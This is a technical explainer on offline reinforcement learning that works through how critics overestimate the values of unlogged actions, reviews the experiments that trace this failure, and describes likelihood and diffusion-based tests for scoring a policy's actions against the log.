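# Measuring out-of-support actions and value overestimation in offline reinforcement learning

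## How offline agents learn values and why those values can fail

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns from numerical rewards which action to take in each situation. Usually the agent learns by trying actions, often in a simulator, and adjusting to the results. An offline agent instead learns from a fixed log of decisions made by other people or programs, and it cannot try anything out during training. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) lists clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education among the applications, since accurate simulators of patients, users and students are hard to build and experiments on real people can do harm.

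An offline agent may choose actions that appear nowhere in its logged data, often because it overestimates the return they will yield. Researchers measure these two faults with different metrics, and it is easy to mistake a measurement of one for a measurement of the other.

### From a log to a value

At each step the agent is in a state s (for a simulated robot, the positions and speeds of its joints), takes an action a (the torques on those joints), receives a reward r and moves to the next state s'. The log is a large collection of records (s, a, r, s'). A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, and π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, or the probability density if actions are continuous. The behaviour policy β is the rule that chose the actions in the log. It may be a mixture of policies, such as those of several human drivers or of one learning program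 at many stages of its training. β is usually unknown, so anyone who needs it must estimate it from the log.

The agent aims to maximize the expected discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10. The critic is a learned function Q(s,a), typically a neural network, that predicts the discounted return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. If the critic is accurate, the agent can choose well by taking the action with the highest Q. When actions are continuous and can't all be searched, a second network, the actor, learns to output actions with high Q.

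The critic learns by bootstrapping, meaning its training targets include its own estimates. For each record in the log, the algorithm computes the target r + γQ(s',a') and moves Q(s,a) towards it. The reward r and next state s' come from the log, but the next action a' comes from the policy the agent is learning. This lets the agent find policies better than β by joining pieces of different trajectories. For example, if the log has some trips from A to B and others from B to C, the agent can learn the way from A to C.

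*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes a mismatch in training. The algorithm fits Q only at actions in the log, but computes its targets with actions from the learned policy. If the pair (s', a') is missing from the log, no record corrects its estimated value.

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) calls the resulting error extrapolation error. One cause is absent data. If the log contains nothing similar to a state-action pair, the estimate of its value can be arbitrarily bad. The paper also identifies two causes that can affect estimates even for actions in the log. First, in a random environment, a finite log gives an inaccurate estimate of how likely each next state is. Second, the training loss weights each state-action pair by how often it occurs in the log, so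 the critic may fit a rare pair poorly even when the learned policy often chooses that action.

### One backup with numbers

A backup is a single update of this kind, which carries value from s' back to s. For example, suppose a logged pair (s,a) has reward r = 1, and γ = 0.9. At s', the log contains one action, whose value of 10 the critic estimates correctly. A second action at s' is not in the log. It gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode, so its true value is 2, but the critic estimates it at 14. An error like this needs no unusual cause, because a network outputs a number for every input, including inputs far from its training data.

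The policy picks the action with the highest estimate, so a' is the unlogged action and the target for (s,a) is 1 + 0.9 × 14 = 13.6. With the logged action, the target would have been 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. The critic therefore learns a wrong value for (s,a), even though the log covers that pair well. The error also carries back to the pair before (s,a). If the reward there is also 1, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 13.6 = 13.24 instead of the correct 10.

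The excess shrinks by a factor of γ with each step back, from 3.6 to 3.24 and so on, but each step can also add new error. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) bounds the total error at a pair by the new fitting error there plus γ times the worst expected error at the next step. If each step adds at most δ, the total can reach δ/(1−γ), or 10δ when γ = 0.9.

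Comparing 13.6 with 10 understates the error, because 10 is the return the agent could have obtained. When the policy runs, it takes the unlogged action and collects 2, so the return from (s,a) is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. The prediction gap, the critic's predicted value of a policy minus the discounted return the policy obtains, is 13.6 − 2.8 = 10.8.

If the critic had made an equally large error in the other direction and estimated the unlogged action's value at −10, the policy would have picked the logged action and the target would have been correct. The agent can therefore overestimate values even when extrapolation errors are not biased upwards. As Fujimoto and colleagues argue, maximization turns errors of either sign into a persistent upward bias. An agent that could still act in the environment would try the action, receive 2 and correct the estimate, but an offline agent cannot. Both 2019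 papers demonstrated the consequences on simulated robots.

The training loss gives no warning either. Once the critic has learned 13.6 for (s,a), its estimate matches its target exactly. The difference between estimate and expected target, the Bellman error, is zero at that pair. All of the error sits at the unlogged action, where the log has no record to expose it. Jiang and Xie state the general relation, which is an exact identity:

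prediction gap = (1/(1−γ)) × the average Bellman error over the pairs that the learned policy visits, with discounted weights.

In the example, the learned policy first visits (s,a), where the Bellman error is 0. One step later it takes the unlogged action, where the error is 14 − 2 = 12. Discounting that error by one step gives 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, the same gap as before. Training reduces the Bellman error on the state-action pairs the behaviour policy visited, but the prediction gap depends on the error at the pairs the learned policy visits. A low loss on the log therefore bounds the gap only to the extent that the log covers those pairs.

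### Support is not closeness

An action a is in the support at state s if the behaviour policy's probability of taking it, β(a|s), is at least some small threshold ε. Actions below the threshold are out-of-support, which many papers call out-of-distribution (OOD). Kumar, Tucker and colleagues define a support constraint as a requirement that the learned policy give zero probability to every out-of-support action. The researcher chooses ε. A high value restricts the policy to actions the behaviour policy took often, which may exclude the best action. Lowering ε makes the best action more likely to be included, but also admits actions for which the critic has little data.

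A support constraint limits which actions the learned policy π can choose, but not how often it chooses each allowed action. Requiring π to stay close to the behaviour distribution is stricter, because π must then choose actions about as often as β did. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) writes this requirement as an upper limit on a divergence D(π, β), which measures how far apart two probability distributions are.

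Limiting a policy to the support and limiting its divergence from β can have very different effects when β is uniformly random. Suppose an environment has one state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0, and β chooses between them by tossing a fair coin at every step. Let γ = 0.9. Any log of decent size contains many examples of both actions, so both values are easy to learn. β averages a reward of 0.5 per step, which gives a discounted return of 5. Always taking the first action gives a return of 10, and this policy lies inside the support for every ε up to 0.5. But its Kullback–Leibler divergence from β, the usual measure, is log 2 (about 0.69), the largest possible for any policy here. A tight limit on divergence would therefore push the agent back towards choosing at random. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues make this objection to the method of Fujimoto and colleagues, which they think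 keeps the policy too close to β.

How closely a policy should follow the logged actions can also vary from state to state. In *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets*, Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022) give the example of driving. Nearly all drivers stop at a red light, but they merge onto a highway in many different ways, often badly. The researchers built a maze with the same property, where the logged actions mostly head for the goal in narrow hallways but wander in wide rooms. Two standard methods, each with one constraint strength for the whole maze, copied the wandering and got stuck in the rooms. With a weaker constraint, they hit the walls in the hallways. Because the maze was designed to illustrate the problem, these results show that it can occur, but not how common it is.

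Support constraints have their own practical difficulty because they require finding the edge of the support. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes maximizing the total probability that the learned policy places inside the support, and acknowledges that this requires a more accurate estimate of the support. To get one, the method fits a diffusion model, a type of generative model, to the logged actions.

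### Two questions, four combinations

Whether the policy left the support is a question about β and the chosen action. Whether the critic is wrong about that action is a question about Q and the return. Every combination of answers is possible. With invented numbers in the style of the backup above:

| | Critic's estimate is accurate | Critic's estimate is too high |
|---|---|---|
| **Chosen action inside the support** | estimate 10, worth 10 | estimate 14, worth 10 |
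| **Chosen action outside the support** | estimate 12, worth 12 | estimate 14, worth 2 |

The standard failure is an inflated estimate for an unlogged action. Inflated estimates for logged actions get less attention. They can come from a finite sample of next states, poor fit on rare pairs, or an error inherited from a later step, as with the 13.6 above. Conservative Q-learning, a remedy from Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, lowers Q at the policy's actions and raises it at logged ones, and they note that it may overestimate actions that are likely under β. Bootstrapping can also fail in ways that more data would not fix. Jiang and Xie restate a 1996 result in which repeated fitting of Q diverges despite infinite data, exact minimization and a one-parameter family of functions that contains the true Q.

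A critic can accurately estimate the value of an unlogged action by generalizing from logged ones. For example, if value is a linear function of speed, records at two speeds determine the value at a third. Jiang and Xie formalize this for the case where Q is linear in known features and the family of linear functions is closed under the Bellman update. The log then only has to cover the feature directions that the policy uses, and the error bound can stay finite even if the policy visits state-action pairs missing from the log. Neural critics have no such guarantee, though they may generalize well in practice.

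The discussion so far covers only actions at states in the log. Critic training evaluates Q only at these states, because s' always comes from a record. Running the policy, however, may lead to states the log does not contain.

### Families of remedy

Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, sort the remedies into policy constraints and methods that estimate the critic's uncertainty. A slightly different grouping fits the two questions better, and in the worked example each family would ideally restore the target of 10:

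- Policy constraints keep the learned policy near β or inside its support, so that a' is the logged action.
- Pessimistic critics lower Q where the log gives little evidence, so that the 14 drops below 10 and no longer attracts the policy.
- Methods that train the critic only on logged actions take a' from the log as well, so that the 14 never enters a target.

In its plainest form, the last approach backs up only the behaviour policy's own actions. In a small gridworld, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues found that this reduced the spread of errors, but the critic then estimated the values of the behaviour policy, which was far from optimal. Most of the evidence on how well the three families keep values accurate comes from one benchmark.

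### The D4RL benchmark

*D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) provides a set of tasks that each pair a log for training with a simulator for evaluation. Researchers can run the trained policy in the simulator (a rollout) and observe its actions and rewards.

Work on overestimation most often uses three locomotion tasks, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, in which a simulated robot has to move forward. In other tasks, a ball (Maze2D) or a four-legged robot (AntMaze) moves through a maze, and in AntMaze the only reward comes at the goal. In the Adroit tasks, a robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom hammers a nail, opens a door, twirls a pen or moves a ball. The rest involve a robot arm in a kitchen, traffic control, and driving from camera images. Logs typically contain a million steps, but the human demonstrations for Adroit's door task contain only 6,729.

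For locomotion the logs differ in who chose the actions:

| Log | Source of the actions | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| random | a randomly initialized policy | 1 million |
| medium | one policy from a training run that stopped early | 1 million |
| medium-replay, or "mixed" | every action from the start of training until the policy reached medium level | about 100,000 to 200,000 |
| medium-expert | half expert, half weaker policy | 2 million |

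Some logs contain only expert data from a fully trained policy. The type of log affects which actions are in the support. A replay log mixes many policies, while an expert log may contain little besides one good action per state.

Fu and colleagues trained soft actor-critic, an algorithm designed for agents that can try out actions, on the HalfCheetah logs with no safeguard. It scored 30.5 on the random log, −4.3 on medium and 1.8 on medium-expert. Behavioural cloning, which imitates the logged actions, scored 2.1, 36.1 and 35.8. Soft actor-critic did best on the log with the worst behaviour, as one would expect if narrow support is the problem. The scores can't confirm this explanation because they don't show which actions the policy chose or what the critic predicted. The same algorithm did badly on every Hopper and Walker2d log.

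Those figures are normalized scores:

score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

A D4RL score of 0 is the average return of an agent that picks actions uniformly at random, which is a different policy from the randomly initialized one that generated the random logs. For locomotion, a score of 100 is the return of a soft actor-critic agent trained by interacting with the environment. On HalfCheetah, that expert earns 12,135, and a policy that earns 5,232 scores 44.4. Other domains use other reference points, such as a hand-designed controller for Maze2D or an estimate of the maximum possible score for AntMaze. The formula uses undiscounted returns, whereas a critic predicts discounted ones. Subtracting a D4RL score from a Q-value therefore doesn't give the prediction gap. Measuring that gap requires a rollout with discounted rewards.

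D4RL is also a poor test of whether a policy should stay close to β or only within its support. Singh and colleagues find that D4RL's tasks lack the state-to-state variation of their maze, and suggest that this may be why methods that keep the policy close to β do so well on the benchmark.

Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) report in *Minari* that D4RL remains the field's default benchmark, although its original logs depend on software that nobody maintains. They regenerated the maze, hand and kitchen logs on current software with the same score formula, but the new data are not identical to the old, and the ball-maze scores use different reference returns. Their new locomotion logs are a separate collection with stronger experts, whose returns are 1.34 times D4RL's reference return on HalfCheetah and 1.49 times on Walker2d, so a score of 100 on these logs represents a higher return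 than a score of 100 on D4RL.

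## Experiments that trace overestimation to unlogged actions

Soft actor-critic may score low on D4RL because it overestimates the values of unlogged actions, but there are other possible explanations. The log may be too small, or the critic may overfit to noise in it. The policy may drift into states that the log doesn't contain and fail there. The cause may also be ordinary maximization bias, in which the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, even for agents that can test their actions. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have varied either the log or the learning rule while keeping most of the set-up fixed.

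### Three logs for one robot

Fujimoto and colleagues trained offline agents on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic algorithm that normally learns by interaction. Another DDPG agent, the behaviour agent, produced each log in one of three ways:

- **Final buffer.** The behaviour agent trained for one million steps, adding heavy Gaussian noise (scale 0.5, on torques that run from −1 to 1) to its actions. The offline agent then learned from all one million records.
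- **Concurrent.** Both agents trained side by side for one million steps. Only the behaviour agent acted, with noise of scale 0.1, but both learned from the same growing store of records.
- **Imitation.** A fully trained agent acted as an expert and collected one million records.

The researchers ran each setting five times. Every 5,000 steps, they measured the policy's average return over ten episodes without noise. To check the critic, they sampled 100 state-action pairs from the log and ran the current policy from each one to the end of the episode.

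In all three settings, the offline agent performed much worse than the agent that generated its log, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. When trained on the expert log, it soon began choosing actions that the expert would not have taken.

The surprising result came from the concurrent experiment, in which two copies of one algorithm learned from the same records, but the copy that did not act performed far worse in every trial. A shortage of data can't explain the gap, because the records were enough for the copy that acted, the behaviour agent, to learn from. Maximization bias alone can't explain it either, because the behaviour agent also maximized over noisy estimates and its values stayed stable. The two agents differed only in their starting weights and in which one acted, and only the behaviour agent could correct its estimates by trying the actions it overrated.

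Fujimoto and colleagues attribute the gap in the concurrent experiment to differences between the states that the two initial policies would visit. State mismatch remains a possible cause of the low returns, but it is a poor explanation of the inflated values. The critic's targets use only next states from the log, so an error that spreads during training must start at a logged state, either from the action the policy picks there or from instability in bootstrapping.

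Unlogged actions alone don't easily explain the final-buffer result. Noise that heavy should have put a wide range of actions into the log, yet the estimates were still unstable. The three logs also differ in several ways, including noise, the skill of the behaviour agent and the number of policies in the mixture, so comparing them can't establish how much coverage is enough.

A cleaner test uses only the expert log and the same algorithm throughout, changing only how far actions can move from the logged ones. Fujimoto and colleagues' proposed remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), generates candidate actions similar to those in the log, and a second network can shift each candidate by at most Φ. When they raised Φ, returns fell and the value estimates became less stable.

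### More records, and more varied ones

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues trained soft actor-critic on expert HalfCheetah logs of different sizes. The returns were negative, which on this task is worse than standing still, but the Q-values were so large that the researchers plotted their logarithms. Adding records did not close this gap, although a larger log should have helped if the critic were simply overfitting.

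This result is evidence against ordinary overfitting as the cause, since overfitting should shrink as the sample grows, and against a shortage of records. But the extra records came from the same expert, so they added few new kinds of action. The experiment doesn't show what effect a larger log from more varied policies would have.

A small log can be enough if it covers the task's states and actions. Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG on 5,000 steps of random actions for each of two toy tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching for a target with a two-joint arm, and it learned both. Each log was 1/200 the size of the Hopper logs, but the state and action spaces were small enough for random behaviour to cover them.

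Kumar, Tucker and colleagues made a similar comparison on larger tasks. They trained TD3, a successor to DDPG that keeps two critics and uses the lower estimate to counter maximization bias, on million-step logs from either a near-optimal policy or a policy that chose actions uniformly at random. TD3 failed on the near-optimal logs but often did well on the random ones, even though those logs contained far worse behaviour. A uniform policy gives every action the same probability, so no action is out-of-support. Both kinds of log had the same number of records and the algorithm was the same, so neither sample size nor maximization bias by itself accounts for the difference.

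This comparison has limitations. It is easy to do well relative to a random log. The two kinds of log also contain different states, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of actions. And even when every action is in the support, the log doesn't contain data on every action. Dividing each of HalfCheetah's six torques into ten bins gives a million combinations, as many as there are records in the whole log, so the critic still has to generalize to nearly every action in nearly every state. A uniform log probably helps because the critic can interpolate between logged actions, whereas an expert log forces it to extrapolate.

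Soft actor-critic's D4RL scores fit this pattern only on HalfCheetah. They are not an exact replication, though, because D4RL's random logs come from a randomly initialized policy, which may not choose actions uniformly.

### A passive learner beside an active one

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developed the concurrent setting into a method called tandem learning. They modelled it on a 1963 psychology experiment by Held and Hein, in which two young animals received the same visual input but only the one that controlled the movement learned to see properly. In tandem learning, an active agent plays an Atari game and learns from the results. A passive agent with the same architecture but different starting weights trains on the same batches of records in the same order.

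Both agents use Double DQN, a form of Q-learning for discrete actions. For each record the target is

r + γQ̄(s', a'), where a' is the action with the highest Q(s', a').

Q̄ is a delayed copy of the network Q. Using one network to choose the action and another to estimate its value reduces maximization bias. The agents trained for 200 million steps on each of 57 games, and the passive agent generally performed worse than the active one. After 100 million steps, the two agents rated different actions highest in more than 75% of states on average.

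Yet the passive critic strongly overestimated some values in only about 12 of the 57 games, so poor offline play and gross overestimation are separate outcomes. To separate the two, Ostrovski and colleagues replaced the passive agent's networks in the target formula with the active agent's. Both agents then trained towards the same targets, which were good enough for the active agent to learn from. The passive critic's values no longer exceeded the active critic's, but the passive agent's play improved only slightly, and it still failed to learn in all but the easiest games, such as Pong. They conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the error but does not cause it.

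They then trained an agent, copied it and froze the original, which kept playing to generate data. The passive copy continued to train on that data. Although it began with good weights and the data came from the policy it started with, its performance still collapsed in all but the easiest games.

To test whether Q-learning was the cause, the researchers also trained the copy by Monte Carlo regression, in which the critic learns to predict the discounted rewards that followed each logged action, with no bootstrapping and no maximum over actions. The critic fitted those returns well, but a policy that usually chose the critic's highest-valued action still collapsed. When they restarted the critic from fresh weights, its policy never did better than random play.

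This failure can occur without bootstrapping or maximization bias in the targets. The remaining source of error is the network's value estimates for actions that the frozen policy rarely took. A maximum is still taken when the greedy policy picks the action with the highest estimate, so the policy will pick a rare action if the network overestimates that action's value enough.

Fujimoto and colleagues give a two-state example of the same problem that can be checked by hand. In state s₀, action a₁ earns 1 and leads to s₁. In s₁, action a₀ earns 0 and leads back to s₀. The log contains only these two records, which show the best possible behaviour. The critic is a kernel method that values an action by averaging over the logged states where it was taken. Each action has one record, so the method gives it the same value in both states. With γ = 0.9, those values are 5.26 for a₁ and 4.74 for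 a₀, and both are exactly right for the logged pairs. But in s₁ the agent now wrongly prefers a₁, which earns nothing there and is worth at most 4.74.

If rarely logged actions are the problem, then adding random actions to the log should help, while other kinds of randomness should not. Ostrovski and colleagues tested both predictions. When the active agent chose random actions more often, the passive agent came closer to matching it. They also tested games that sometimes replaced the agent's choice with its previous action, which makes the games less predictable without adding new choices to the log. This had no substantial effect.

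Their other variations bear on the rival explanations:

- **Log size.** Atari agents keep a buffer of the latest million records. A larger buffer for the passive agent helped somewhat, but mostly delayed its decline. The researchers suspect that size explains why Agarwal and colleagues had obtained strong offline results on Atari with logs of 200 million records. Too little data, in the sense of too little variety, is still a live explanation.
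- **Amount of training.** Extra updates on the same records made the passive agent worse, so it was not undertrained. That is also what one would expect from overfitting, and Ostrovski and colleagues draw this comparison themselves. The Monte Carlo critic shows that the error can sit at rare actions while the fit to the logged returns is good.
- **The agent's own experience.** When 10–20% of the training data came from the passive agent's own play, the gap shrank substantially, and with half it vanished. The new data correct overrated actions, but they also cover the states that the passive agent visits, so this result can't separate the two causes.
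- **The network.** When the passive agent took all its lower layers from the active agent and trained only the final linear layer, it matched the active agent. The failure evidently depends on how the network generalizes. The effect of network size is unclear, because the main text and the appendix report opposite directions for both width and depth.

The researchers conjecture from these results that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed log unless it is strongly regularized. That goes beyond their evidence, which comes mostly from one family of algorithms with no protection against unlogged actions. DDPG's success with random data on the toy tasks is a modest counterexample. The narrower claim that the failure can occur without bootstrapping is much better supported.

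### One step of improvement or many

*Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) varies how often an offline agent improves its policy, whereas the Atari experiments vary who acts and what the critic learns from. The one-step method fits a critic to the behaviour policy's values, improves the policy once against that critic and stops, so training the critic never requires estimating the value of another policy's actions. The multi-step method then fits a new critic to the improved policy, improves the policy again and repeats, training to convergence each time. The iterative method alternates single small updates to the critic and the policy, as most offline algorithms do.

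All three methods used the same rule for improvement, which maximizes Q minus a penalty for divergence from β. Each got the best of six penalty strengths, which the researchers chose by running the policies in the simulator. The normalized scores are means over ten training runs:

| Log | One-step | Multi-step | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| Walker2d medium | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
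| Hopper medium | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 93.5 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 110.9 | 76.3 | 108.2 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 102.1 | 101.3 | 82.7 |
| HalfCheetah random | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
| Walker2d random | 6.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Hopper random | 7.8 | 15.4 | 9.7 |

The one-step method was clearly best on the medium logs. The methods were closer on the medium-expert logs, where the multi-step score for Walker2d varied widely between runs. In *You Only Evaluate Once*, Goo and Niekum (2021) independently proposed a baseline that evaluates a policy only once and that iterative methods should outperform. They found it competitive on part of D4RL.

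The logs are the same across each row of the table, so a shortage of data can't by itself explain why more steps do worse. The one-step method's best penalty was usually weaker than the other methods', so a stronger constraint doesn't explain its advantage either. Unless the penalty was strong, the iterative method often improved for a while and then got sharply worse.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues then asked why further steps do harm. One candidate is distribution shift, their name for the difficulty of evaluating a policy that behaves unlike β. The other, which they call iterative error exploitation, arises because the policy is a product of the critic's past mistakes. Suppose the critic makes an error ε(s,a) each time it fits a target, and suppose the error is about the same whichever policy it evaluates. Then

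estimated value = true value + expected discounted sum of ε along the policy's path.

The critic's errors act as extra rewards, such as the false reward of 12 for the unlogged action in the previous section's worked example. Each improvement step moves the policy towards these false rewards, and the next critic has similar errors because it is trained on the same records.

To separate the two candidate explanations, the researchers saved policies from iterative runs on the HalfCheetah medium log and trained new critics for them from scratch, on fresh data from the same behaviour policy, β. They then compared the critics' estimates with rollouts from 1,000 logged pairs. The new critics' squared errors tended to grow as the policies moved away from β, as expected from distribution shift, but their estimates lacked the upward bias of the original critics. Both kinds of critic had to extrapolate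 to unlogged actions. But each policy had selected its actions by exploiting the original critic's errors, so the new critic's errors on those actions were more or less random.

This is a kind of maximization bias, but not the ordinary kind that new experience soon corrects. It can also occur without unlogged actions. Brandfonbrener and colleagues reproduced it in a gridworld with one good state, worth 1, and many bad states whose noisy rewards average −0.5. With 100 logged trajectories of 100 steps each, a few bad states look good by chance, and repeated improvement steers the policy towards them. All the error there comes from noisy rewards in a finite log, and an action with no records is the extreme case of such limited data.

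On the random logs, extra policy-improvement steps helped on HalfCheetah and Hopper. Random behaviour covers the actions better, which reduces the errors the learned policy can exploit. The random policy's values are also a poor guide to good behaviour, so a single step brings little improvement. When the researchers mixed HalfCheetah's random and medium logs, even a small share of medium data was enough for the one-step method to perform better.

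In these experiments, taking many steps also means that every new policy feeds back into the critic. Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, separated the number of steps from this feedback. They started with TD3+BC, which adds to TD3 a penalty on the squared distance between the policy's action and the logged one. They then trained a chain of up to four actors, using the penalty to tie the first to the logged actions and each later actor to the one before it. Only the first actor supplied actions for the critic's targets, and only the last ran in the simulator. A number T sets how freely the whole chain may move, and each of the K actors gets T/K.

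For T between 1.5 and 10, four-actor chains averaged 79.9 on nine D4RL locomotion tasks, while a single actor averaged 41.9. Most of the gain came from the first actor in the chain, since the last actor scored only about 9 points above the first, which puts the first at roughly 71. The first actor does better than the single actor because it gets only a quarter of T and therefore stays closer to the logged actions. At T = 6, for example, it gets 1.5, the setting at which the single actor did best. Distance measurements are consistent with this explanation. The actor used for the critic's targets stayed closer to the logged actions than TD3+BC's actor did, while the actor run in the simulator went further from them. Choi and colleagues did not establish that the critic was more accurate, so the link to overestimation is still an inference from returns.

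They also tried chains with implicit Q-learning, whose critic trains only on logged actions. On the expert logs for Hopper and HalfCheetah, a single actor that imitated the better logged actions kept a high return at T = 1.5, but longer chains collapsed. As with the Monte Carlo critic on Atari, keeping unlogged actions out of the critic's targets did not protect a policy that then searched the critic for high values.

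## Scoring chosen actions against the log

In most of the experiments so far, researchers inferred from returns and Q-values that a policy had chosen unlogged actions. They can also compare the policy's actions directly with the log. This requires only the log and the trained policy, with no rollouts, and doesn't use the rewards or the critic.

### The likelihood test

In a continuous action space, a policy almost never repeats a logged action exactly, so a search for exact matches would put every action outside the log. The likelihood test measures how probable such an action was under the behaviour policy:

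1. Split the log into two parts by whole trajectories. Consecutive steps are so alike that splitting single records would put near-copies in both parts.
2. Fit a behaviour model β̂(a|s) to one part, usually by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the logged actions most probable.
3. Compute log β̂(a|s) for the logged actions in the other part.
4. Set a threshold at a low percentile of these scores, such as the 1st.
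5. Let the trained policy choose an action in each of the same held-out states, and score it with the same model.
6. Report the fraction of the policy's actions that score below the threshold.

The percentile replaces the support threshold ε. The test also works when many policies produced the log. *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines the behaviour policy as the log's distribution of actions given the state. This distribution exists regardless of how many policies collected the data.

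The simplest behaviour model is a network that outputs a mean μᵢ(s) and a standard deviation σᵢ(s) for each action dimension i. The score is then

log β̂(a|s) = −Σᵢ [ (aᵢ − μᵢ(s))² / (2σᵢ(s)²) + log σᵢ(s) + ½ log 2π ].

Suppose the model for a single action dimension is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The mean action gets the maximum score, 1.38. (Log densities can be positive because densities can exceed 1.) Under this model, 99% of logged actions lie within 2.58 standard deviations of the mean, so the two-sided 1% cutoff is 1.38 − 2.58²/2, or about −1.93. An action of 0.35 is 3.5 standard deviations from the mean and scores 1.38 − 0.35²/0.02 = −4.74, far below the cutoff, so the test flags it.

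An absolute cutoff would be hard to choose because densities depend on units. If the same torques were recorded on a scale from −10 to 10 instead of −1 to 1, every log density would fall by 2.30 per dimension. A percentile cutoff would fall by the same amount.

To deal with this difficulty, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Uncertainty Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead rank a set of sampled actions by estimated density, treat the top N as inside the log's distribution and penalize the critic's values for the rest. On the Walker2d medium log, they tried N at 50, 100, 600 and 1,100, and 100 gave the best returns. Ranking may be good enough for training, but it can't measure how often a policy leaves the support, because N fixes how many sampled actions count as inside. Even if every sampled action were in the support, all but N would count as outside.

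### False alarms and missed actions

A 1% threshold flags about 10 supported actions in every 1,000 steps, even if the policy is identical to β. The baseline for the reported fraction is therefore 1%, not zero. If the 1,000 actions were independent, the number of false alarms would typically vary by about 3 in either direction, and it varies more when neighbouring steps resemble each other. A rule that no action may fall below the threshold would be useless, since even a policy identical to β would break it in almost every run of 1,000 steps.

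Averaging the scores avoids the threshold but can hide the problem. In *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022) start from the condition that the behaviour density must exceed a threshold at every state. Because that gives too many constraints to solve, they require only that the average log density exceed it. In the one-dimensional example, the logged actions have an average log density of 0.88. A policy that takes the mean action in 92% of states and the action 0.35 in the other 8% averages 0.89, slightly above the log, although 8% of its actions are far from the logged actions. The fraction of actions below the threshold would reveal this.

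How many out-of-support actions a test misses is harder to establish, because it requires actions known to be outside. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalization*, publish such figures for a score based on how badly a diffusion model reconstructs an action after adding noise to it. They applied it to 5,000 samples from a log and to 5,000 synthetic outliers at each of three noise scales:

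| Noise scale | Outliers caught | Logged samples flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58.2% | 0.86% | 0.964 |
| 1.0 | 96.6% | 0.86% | 0.998 |
| 5.0 | 100% | 0.86% | 1.000 |

AUROC is the probability that a random outlier gets a more suspicious score than a random logged sample. At the smallest noise scale it is 0.964, so the score ranks the two groups well, but a threshold strict enough to keep false alarms under 1% missed 42% of the outliers.

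At this noise scale, 98.5% of the flagged samples were real outliers. That figure depends on the share of outliers in the test set, which was half. If only 2% of a policy's actions were outside the support, the same detector would flag about 1.2% of all actions correctly and 0.8% wrongly, so roughly four in ten flags would be false alarms. The detector would therefore be unreliable for identifying individual unsupported actions.

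It could still estimate how many there are. If the false-alarm rate is α, the detection rate is d and the test flags a fraction f of the policy's actions, then the true fraction outside is

(f − α) / (d − α).

With the rates above, a policy with 5% of its actions flagged would have about 7.2% outside the data's support. This correction assumes that the policy's unsupported actions are as easy to detect as the synthetic ones. That is doubtful, because the policy selects its actions for high Q-values, while the synthetic ones are generated from noise.

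There is some evidence that it matters whether unlogged actions come from the learned policy or are drawn at random. In *Diverse Randomized Value Functions*, Yu, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained a group of critics to disagree about unlogged actions, so that the disagreement could serve as a warning. On the HalfCheetah medium log, the agent scored 69.2 when they drew those actions from the learned policy. It scored only 0.5 when they drew them at random from the whole action range, evidently because random actions didn't cover the ones that caused trouble.

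Another way to get test cases is to treat samples from a second log as outliers. Wang, Zhou and colleagues trained their diffusion model on one D4RL log and scored samples from another log of the same robot, and the errors were clearly larger on the second log. But the outlier labels are rough. For example, one pair compares HalfCheetah's medium log with its medium-expert log, half of which comes from a weaker policy whose actions may be much like those in the medium log. The logs also contain different states, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the actions.

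Published methods sometimes set the threshold to improve the agent rather than to measure how many actions are out of support. For 11 of the 15 locomotion logs, Wang, Zhou and colleagues put the cutoff at the 99th percentile of reconstruction error on the training data, which gives a 1% false-alarm rate on that data. They used the 80th percentile for the expert and medium-expert logs of HalfCheetah and Hopper, and the 60th or 80th for the pen-twirling task. At the 60th percentile, 40% of the logged actions count as outside. They lowered the cutoff on narrow logs because a stricter test helped the agent there. The fraction of chosen actions outside such a cutoff is hard to interpret without the same fraction for logged actions.

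### High scores for untypical actions

The test flags only low scores, but an action can also be untypical because it scores too high. Suppose there are six action dimensions, as on HalfCheetah, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The mean action scores 6 × 1.38 = 8.30. Logged actions score 0.5 lower per dimension on average, so their average is 5.30. Only about 0.4% of them score above 8, because a random draw is nearly always some way from the mean in at least a few dimensions. A policy that always outputs the mean action therefore scores higher than almost any logged action, even though it doesn't behave as β did.

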